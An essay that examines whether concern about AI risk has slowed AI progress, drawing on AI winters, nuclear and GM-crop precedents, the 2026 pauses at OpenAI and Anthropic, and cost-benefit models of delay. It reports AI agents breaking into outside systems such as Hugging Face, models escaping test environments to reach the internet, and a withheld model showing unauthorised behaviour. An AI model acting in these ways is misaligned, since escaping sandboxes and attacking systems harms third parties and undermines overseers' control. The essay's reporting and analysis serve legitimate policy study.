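Atkinson was mostly concerned about money and backlash. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, made a similar complaint on the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026. He said about 90 per cent of the messaging was about the end of the world, and "doomer" talk was scaring people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. Andrew Ng has worried more about regulation, warning in 2023 that fear of extinction could lead to licensing rules that would crush open-source AI.

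Moving staff to safety work does not always slow an AI lab's progress. Training with human feedback, for example, began as safety research and made chatbots far more useful. But an engineer who spends a year protecting a model from theft probably does little to make the next model more capable.

### What would count as a slowdown

Atkinson's claim compares the actual world with one in which nobody warned about AI risk, and we can observe only the first. Investment and worry also tend to rise together, because impressive systems cause both. Investment could therefore rise every year even if worry slowed its growth.

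Even if worry about AI risk slowed investment only slightly each year, the effect could compound into a large one. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, puts companies' worldwide investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, roughly thirteen times as much as ten years earlier, which is growth of about 29 per cent a year. If growth would have been 35 per cent a year without the worry, investment would have grown about twentyfold, and worry would have reduced 2024 investment by about a third. A chart of investment would not reveal this, because the line would rise steeply either way.

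Nobody can rule out a mild slowdown of this kind. But if worry about AI risk cut off funding or stopped progress, the effect would be much larger, and we should see investment fall or progress slow soon after a burst of alarm.

Individual decisions are better evidence of whether worry has slowed AI than totals are. If a company stops training a model, or a government refuses a licence, outsiders can ask what reason it gave and whether it had another. Comparing laboratories also helps, because if worry slows research, the least worried ones should pull ahead.

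### AI winters, reactors and crops

AI research has lost funding before because its results disappointed funders, not because people feared it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and reported that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He thought methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively. Support for AI then collapsed at all but a few British universities. American military funders lost patience around the same time. A second slump followed in the late 1980s, when companies found that expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, were expensive to maintain and broke easily.

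Researchers call these slumps AI winters, and disappointment caused both. Lighthill slowed British AI by arguing that it didn't work, a view much closer to Brooks's skepticism than to Musk's worry about AI risk.

Nuclear power is a better precedent for ITIF's argument. In November 1978 Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point not to switch on a finished reactor at Zwentendorf. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came four months later, so the voters were reacting to a danger they had mostly heard about from campaigners. Germany shut eight reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, and closed its last three in 2023. The American case is less clear, because utilities there were cancelling orders well before Three Mile Island as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than planned.

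Genetically modified crops fit the claim best because no comparable accident set off the opposition. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Researchers developed "golden rice" in the late 1990s to help prevent vitamin A deficiency, but no country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024.

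Opponents of nuclear reactors and genetically modified crops could appeal to authorities with the power to refuse approval. A reactor needs a licence before it starts, and a company needs approval before it sells modified seed in Europe. In the United States, where the government made approval much easier, farmers quickly adopted modified maize and soya. Between 2015 and 2025, a company needed no licence to train an AI model, and in most countries it needed none to release one. So even if the public had feared AI as much as modified food, that fear could have had much less effect.

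### From the Luddite Award to 2025

Nvidia's revenue was $5 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2016, the month of the Luddite Award. In the year that ended in January 2025 it was $130 billion, most of it from chips for AI. This growth is among the better evidence that worry about AI risk did not stop money from going into AI, though Huang could fairly say that his company's revenue might have been even higher without the worry.

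The most direct attempt to slow AI in this period was the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Musk signed it and founded a new AI company, xAI, in the same month. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting an early version of the letter, not complying with it. GPT-5 came out more than two years later. There is little reason to think the letter caused that wait, though it may have made the wait more comfortable for OpenAI.

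Progress did not slow after the letter either, although it was the most prominent warning the field had yet received. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, which allows comparison between models evaluated on different tests. GPT-4 scores 125.8, and o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, scores 142.3. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Without the worry, the rate might have reached 20, but it still nearly doubled soon after the letter.

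Regulators occasionally stopped AI products. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023 because of concerns about personal data and children's access, not superintelligence.

California came closest to a law based on worry about catastrophe with SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued developers if they failed to take reasonable care and a disaster followed. Russell supported the bill. Opponents included Ng, Yann LeCun, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Ng argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the technology itself, since nobody holds the maker of an electric motor responsible when someone else builds it into a bomb.

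Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so it never slowed anything directly. Its passage through the legislature shows that worry about AI risk had become politically powerful. Opponents' fear that the bill would hold back innovation was powerful too. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It does not let the state forbid a company to train or release a model.

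Companies sometimes delayed releasing their own models. In 2019, OpenAI waited nine months to release the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would misuse it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Anthropic probably lost a head start by waiting, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, so the public waited only a few months longer for a capable chatbot.

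### Laboratories that grew out of worry

Concern about AI also sped up the field by persuading people to build AI themselves. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, a hundred times what Musk had given for safety research in January 2015, but paid only a fraction of it. OpenAI later built the GPT series and started the chatbot boom.

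Altman has traced the connection back further, writing in 2023 that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky is one of Altman's fiercest critics, so Altman may have enjoyed saying this, but he was well placed to know what influenced the decision to start OpenAI.

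Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that they hoped to start a "race to the top", in which a careful company attracts staff and customers and its competitors copy its safety practices to keep up. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He admits that the example works best if Anthropic leads the field, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

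The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic's competitors copy its speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers even those practices badly inadequate. Amodei defends the company by arguing that others would have built powerful AI anyway. That is probably true, but a strong extra competitor can still make it arrive sooner.

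By 2025 Meta had fallen behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which had founders who took AI risk seriously. Meta had spent enormous sums, and LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, dismissed the danger. Many other things separate these companies, so the comparison does not prove that worry helps, but it is some evidence against the view that worry seriously slows the people who feel it.

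Warnings about AI risk have not deterred investors. Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, and 93 of the filing's 335 pages dealt with risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages on risks. The risks Anthropic listed included AI systems that take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. The sale then raised about $81 billion, the most in history. Anthropic had already raised $141 billion before the sale and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

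thezvi also thought that the documents played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly. Perhaps investors took the warnings for lawyers' boilerplate. Even so, Atkinson had expected talk of doomsday to frighten money away, and here the company best known for such talk had a record sale.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to stop some of their work. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents, made public between July and September, in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests of the systems' hacking skills.

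After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the pause to the break-in. OpenAI spent the time securing its research systems and expanding its monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and smaller training runs soon resumed. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

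In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, but did not say so until 23 October. To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out. In a statement that appears in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it admitted that the agents had reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI said it had repaired these flaws before resuming training. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found further weaknesses and had not verified the company's repairs to those.

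OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

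Anthropic's stoppages were more varied. It suspended some hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning after its models got out of a test environment and into real computer systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. It also delayed its next frontier model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic had already held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the critical newsletter Tech Trenches.

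| Company | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | Probably precaution, since Anthropic disclosed no incidents until July |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | The July incident |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The July incident |
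| Anthropic | Some hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer | Incidents during tests |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model's access to the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Successor released 17 November | The model's behaviour in internal tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Precaution, by Anthropic's account |
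| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | No end date by early December | Safeguards against misuse not yet good enough |

### Whether argument or events caused them

OpenAI stopped work because of what its models had done. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers has ordinary reasons to stop and fix it, whether or not anyone worries about superintelligence. Atkinson warned that imagined dangers would scare funders, but OpenAI's pauses look more like a response to an actual fault, as when an airline grounds its planes.

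Years of worry about AI risk may still have affected how long OpenAI stopped. A company with no interest in it might have fixed the configuration error in September and restarted the same afternoon.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence that worry about AI risk has slowed AI. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor any credible concern that one had occurred had caused the delay. He wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. If those were the only reasons, a safety argument delayed the training of a frontier model, which is the kind of outcome ITIF had feared.

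But one of those reasons would persuade any company, since a model that costs billions to develop is worth protecting from theft. Anthropic gave investors only this reason in October, according to NDTV. The timing also suggests that events mattered. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower progress, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer, and by November Amodei's own company had had several incidents. He had known the arguments for ten years without publicly delaying pretraining on this scale, so recent events probably made them more persuasive.

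Outsiders also cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough to continue. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

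The best evidence that worry has slowed AI research is Anthropic's reassignment of staff. Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety projects. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of others had already moved and that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. OpenAI shifted resources in the same direction in August, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). Of the four ways worry could slow research, moving effort from building AI to controlling it is the one that visibly happened in 2026.

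Investors did not seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weaker evidence of investors' views because, as Tech Trenches notes, a major stock index was adding the company that day and the funds that track the index had to buy shares.

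A law could cause larger delays than these voluntary ones. Amodei has proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington. Anthropic told its investors that a serious incident at *any* leading laboratory could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. If so, accidents threaten the industry more than warnings about them do, and safety work that prevents an accident might also prevent a slowdown.

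### How much progress the pauses cost

The pauses have had little visible effect on Epoch Capabilities Index scores. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released two weeks after announcing its first training pause, scores 167. The increase works out to about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 points a year that Epoch found since September 2024.

Even a complete halt would have been hard to see. At 14 points a year, the progress lost in a pause of *d* days is

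14 × *d* / 365

This comes to about one point for OpenAI's two training pauses, which lasted 25 days in total, and 1.6 points for Anthropic's six weeks. The 11 days in September come to about 0.4 points, and Epoch's tables differ by that much on the score of a single model, o1. These figures are upper limits for pauses of those lengths, because some work continued. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research would make up for part of Anthropic's delay, though by no means all of it.

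Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right about the race between them, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But the delay slows the whole field by six weeks only if the other companies wait too. If they don't, it mostly changes which company leads.

Six weeks is also small compared with the speedup at Anthropic, where METR estimated that the pace of work on well-specified tasks had doubled. If that pace held and the company lost six weeks completely, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

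When a laboratory holds back a release, the public loses more than the laboratory, which can go on using the model itself. Exame reports that the two companies' unreleased models surpassed anything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones inside the laboratory permanently. Anthropic has begun to limit such internal use on a small scale. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making later models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

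The index includes only models that Epoch can test. If laboratories withhold more of their best systems, the published trend could flatten even though their internal research has not slowed, and a skeptic could mistake that for the slowdown ITIF predicted. Anthropic's pretraining delay will not affect the scores until the company releases the postponed model.

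## Whether slower progress would be a loss

Suppose that worry about AI risk eventually slows AI by a year or more. That counts against the worry only if people lose more from the delay than they gain in safety.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who created the first widely used web browser, thinks slower AI progress would be an enormous loss. According to Fortune (2023), his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* promised shared wealth, higher productivity and better work in fields from medicine to the arts. NAB Amplify, a site for broadcasters, reports that he considers developing AI a moral obligation. In an October 2023 manifesto, he wrote that if people hold AI back, the deaths it could have prevented are a form of murder.

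Andreessen is right that slowing AI means more people die, and many safety proponents agree with him. Dario Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But Andreessen is wrong to call the delay murder. A regulator who spends a year testing a new drug also lets some patients die, and we accept this because the drug might have killed more.

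### A rule for when to wait

A delay is worth having when

Δ*p* × *L* > *B*

Here Δ*p* is how much the delay reduces the chance of catastrophe, *L* is what the catastrophe would destroy, and *B* is the benefit people forgo while they wait.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. A year's delay is then worth having if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 62 million / 8 billion, or about 0.78 percentage points.

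If a year's delay for safety work cut the risk from 10 per cent to 8, it would save 160 million expected lives and lose 62 million, so people should wait, but they should not wait if it cut the risk only to 9.8 per cent, because it would then save just 16 million.

The risk starts at 10 per cent in both cases, so whether to delay AI depends on how quickly the risk falls as well as how high it is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and safety research is hopeless has a good reason never to build superintelligence, but hardly any reason to delay it by a year.

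This value of *B* favors Andreessen, because no technology will prevent every death from its first day, and new drugs will still need trials on patients. If AI prevented only one death in ten, a year's delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths, and even the smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay. Counting lost income as well as lost lives would raise *B* again.

### Counting only people alive today

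Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the academic case for worrying about superintelligence, has since argued against long delays in building it. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

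(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a delay want to launch later.

Bostrom therefore considers waiting while safety improves. He finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, and that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. For example, if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and the rule above requires each year of waiting to lower it by at least 0.78 percentage points, very slow progress never meets that threshold, while very fast progress soon leaves too little risk for another year of waiting to meet it.

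| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Gain in the first year | How long to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | Not at all |
| 10% | 2 points | About nine years |
| 90% | 18 points | Two years |

His basic timing model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It uses a constant yearly risk of death of 2.5 per cent, which leaves people an average of 40 more years to live. Only about 0.8 per cent of people die each year, because so many are young. A model with realistic ages would show less harm from the first years of waiting.

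Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent. But Bostrom does not claim to have found the best date overall. In a note to an online version of the paper, he warns that it leaves out other important factors, including the interests of people not yet born.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper, that if humanity's descendants could settle other stars, every second of delay would forgo at least a hundred trillion potential lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, or 1 per cent of that time.

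This conclusion holds only if the future is long. In the example based on Thorstad's work, where humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, it can expect only about 500 more years. A ten-year delay would take up 2 per cent of that time, so it would have to reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. If humanity could expect a million years, the same delay would take up 0.001 per cent.

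Bostrom's two papers therefore answer different questions. Someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a delay of at most a few years, unless the risk is very high and falls slowly. Someone who gives future generations equal weight, and expects many of them, should accept a delay of decades for a small gain in safety.

### What extra wealth is worth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024, imagines an AI that raises income by a share *g* every year but has a chance *δ* of ending humanity each year. People should keep using it as long as

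*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 worth of goods, so *v* is roughly 6.

Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year. A yearly risk of 1 per cent would count as a loss of 6 per cent, which is less than the growth, so people should use the AI. If the risk is 2 per cent, the loss rises to 12 per cent and they should stop at once. Jones admits he made up both risk figures, and he thinks either could be right.

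How long people should keep using the AI at the lower risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer while accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume instead that well-being has a ceiling. In one such version of the model, an American's well-being is 6 today, would be 6.5 if income doubled, and could never exceed 7. People should then stop using the AI after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

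With this ceiling, even infinite wealth would add little to well-being. Raising well-being from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven if incomes otherwise stood still. Jones gets half that, about 7 per cent, because ordinary growth would bring part of the gain anyway.

Longer lives change the answer much more. The table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking in Jones's model for AI that brings 10 per cent growth or infinite wealth.

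| How quickly extra income loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (almost no ceiling) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Quickly | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Very quickly | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

So Andreessen's promise of better medicine is a much stronger argument for speed than his promise of wealth, at least for people already well off. Jones notes that poor people gain more from extra income and would reasonably accept more risk to get it. A slowdown might therefore not suit Malawians even if it suits Americans.

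In the model, a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and adopting their view would lower every figure in the table.

Jones's results on future generations seem to contradict Bostrom's. If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk towards zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk, to above 90 per cent in one of Jones's examples, because every later generation would live longer too.

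The contradiction disappears if people can delay AI. Jones compares using AI with never using it, so refusing it deprives all later generations of longer lives. With a ten-year delay, people would lose only ten years of those benefits. Jones writes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall. Tom Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to the model. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, the results favored a pause in some cases.

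### What safety proponents have said about slowing

At the 2015 debate in Washington, Nate Soares of MIRI said, "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI,'" according to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*. He objected that the field spent billions of dollars a year making machines more capable and very little on making them conform to human goals. Robert Atkinson still accused some of the panellists of Luddism.

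Stuart Russell argued that safety is part of AI research just as it is part of civil engineering, where making sure a bridge stays up is part of building it and not a separate profession. On this view, safety work doesn't slow AI, because a machine that pursues the wrong goal is a failed piece of AI.

In December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts challenged others who shared her worries about AI with an essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Many people who thought AI might kill everyone had dismissed slowing it as hopeless, or as hostile to colleagues in AI laboratories. She pointed out that societies have held back other technologies with obvious uses, such as human cloning. She also questioned whether countries were trapped in a race, since a country gains nothing by building AI first if that AI kills its people too.

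The open letter asking for a six-month pause came three months later. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those weaker models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Soares changed his position the most. In 2025 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, but only after a very long delay.

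By July 2026, some of the people building AI were themselves raising the question of slower progress. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. At one count, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement. It warns that automated research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

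The signatories wanted a way to slow down if they needed to, as thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement.

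In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the slowdown itself. Amodei was worried by the speed of recent progress and by the attack on Hugging Face. He feared a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could now study models capable of deception and hacking.

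If he is right, the delay passes the test above. Halving a 10 per cent risk in two years would save 400 million expected lives, while at most 124 million would be lost to the delay. But nobody has measured how much a year of delay reduces the risk, and he gives no figure.

Amodei's detailed proposals would delay progress by much less than a year. In November, he suggested a law that would make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous AI by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

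Even a small safety benefit would also justify a delay that short. If AI would have prevented every death in the world, a three-day delay would mean about 510,000 deaths, and the extra safety work would only have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about one in 16,000 to make up for them.

### How far the early suspicion was right

Some skeptics suspected in 2015 that worry about AI would lead to demands to slow it, and they were right. Within ten years, Soares went from denying that he wanted to stop AI to calling for a global ban. Some politicians now agree with him. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

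This does not show that Soares secretly wanted a ban in 2015. He was asking for more safety research then, and MIRI has since reported that its most promising projects largely failed. Someone who loses hope of solving a problem before a deadline has an obvious reason to want a later one. Amodei also changed his mind after developments that had not happened by 2015, including AI helping to build AI and AI agents attacking real companies.

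The demands also vary too much to justify calling everyone who makes them a Luddite. Amodei, for example, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi complains that he does not explain why a pause would be undesirable if every country joined it.

Even if a skeptic is right about the demands, they still have to show that slowing progress does more harm than good. That is easy only if human-level AI is so distant that Δ*p* is close to zero.

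### Whether progress would jump afterwards

During a pause in training, companies would still make chips and researchers would still develop new ideas. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. After a two-year pause, a laboratory could immediately use four times as much, so progress that would have taken two years might take a few months. People would then have less time to notice problems. Sam Altman made this argument in a February 2023 OpenAI statement that favoured reaching AGI early and then moving slowly.

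The jump in AI progress after a pause would probably not cancel out all the time gained. If AI only catches up to the level it would have reached anyway, dangerous systems arrive no earlier than they would have without a pause, and safety researchers have had two more years. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train better models. A long waiting period between models avoids much of the problem, because progress continues in smaller steps.

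Bostrom would often favor moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. This agrees with Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023. But a company is under the most pressure to continue when it has just built something extremely valuable, and a model can do harm before deployment, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

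### Whether rivals would gain

A slowdown may also hand the lead to someone less careful. Suppose that a year's delay reduces the risk by 2 points if the main rival also slows down, but raises it by 3 points if the rival goes ahead. If *q* is the chance that the rival slows down, the delay is worth its cost when

2*q* − 3(1 − *q*) > 0.78

The rival has to be at least 76 per cent likely to join. A country with a long lead needs less assurance, because it can slow down for a while without being overtaken.

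Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an August 2026 essay that a policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead (discussed in Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*). After Amodei's September essay, Zuckerberg replied that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe pace without an industry agreement. He said that nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions and that companies are liable for harm. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months for safety and security without asking anyone else to wait, according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*.

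Meta's delay is a good example of a voluntary slowdown. It is also hard to reconcile with his warning about a single month, although a policy would delay every American company and Meta delayed only itself. His incentives work better for ordinary faults than for catastrophes. A company that waits bears the full loss when customers leave for competitors, but a company that causes a catastrophe can't pay more in damages than it owns. *L* in the formula is therefore far smaller for the company than for everyone else. Punto Informatico reports that in early August Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during an outside evaluation.

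Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, goes too far in concluding that Meta's progress has ended any hope of pacing because coordination fails if one party refuses. One company's refusal makes a voluntary agreement much harder to keep, but a law would bind Meta too, which is one reason Amodei wants legislation.

A law requires a willing government, and Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration did accept some of the measures that pacing would need. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading companies, recommends steps similar to his proposal to place outside evaluators in each company. He also welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

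China, like Trump, reacted coldly. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. China had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wants to slow AI without letting China overtake the US. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his measures to prevent that, including restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting models from theft.

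How much this matters depends on how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei hopes a year or two would be enough, and thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make China manageable. Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the lead, so he thinks a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

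## Who holds the view and what each side says about the other's motives

AI100 is a Stanford University project that started in 2014 and is meant to run for a century. Every five years it asks a panel of experts to assess the state of AI. The panels of 2016 and 2026 described the danger very differently.

### Stanford's panels

Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) with 15 others. The group found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They wrote that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. They also made the stronger claim that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

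The 2016 panel also thought that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided, since AI is not one thing and its risks differ from field to field. It made the slowing claim too, fearing that scare-mongering would turn the public against useful technology. But it wanted governments to gain more expertise in AI and asked for more research on fairness, security and privacy.

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark objected as soon as the report came out, and Russell responded more fully in *Human Compatible*. As far as he knew, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly said that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He compared the panel to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would be no cure, and complained that it offered no argument or evidence.

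Russell was right about that sentence, but the panel's main finding was narrower and has held up better. It covered life in a typical North American city up to 2030, and most of that period has passed without AI threatening humanity's survival.

The next report, in 2021, was mostly about present harms. According to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*, it called for attention to everyday uses of AI and to the ways people were abusing it. (HAI is the Stanford institute that runs the project.)

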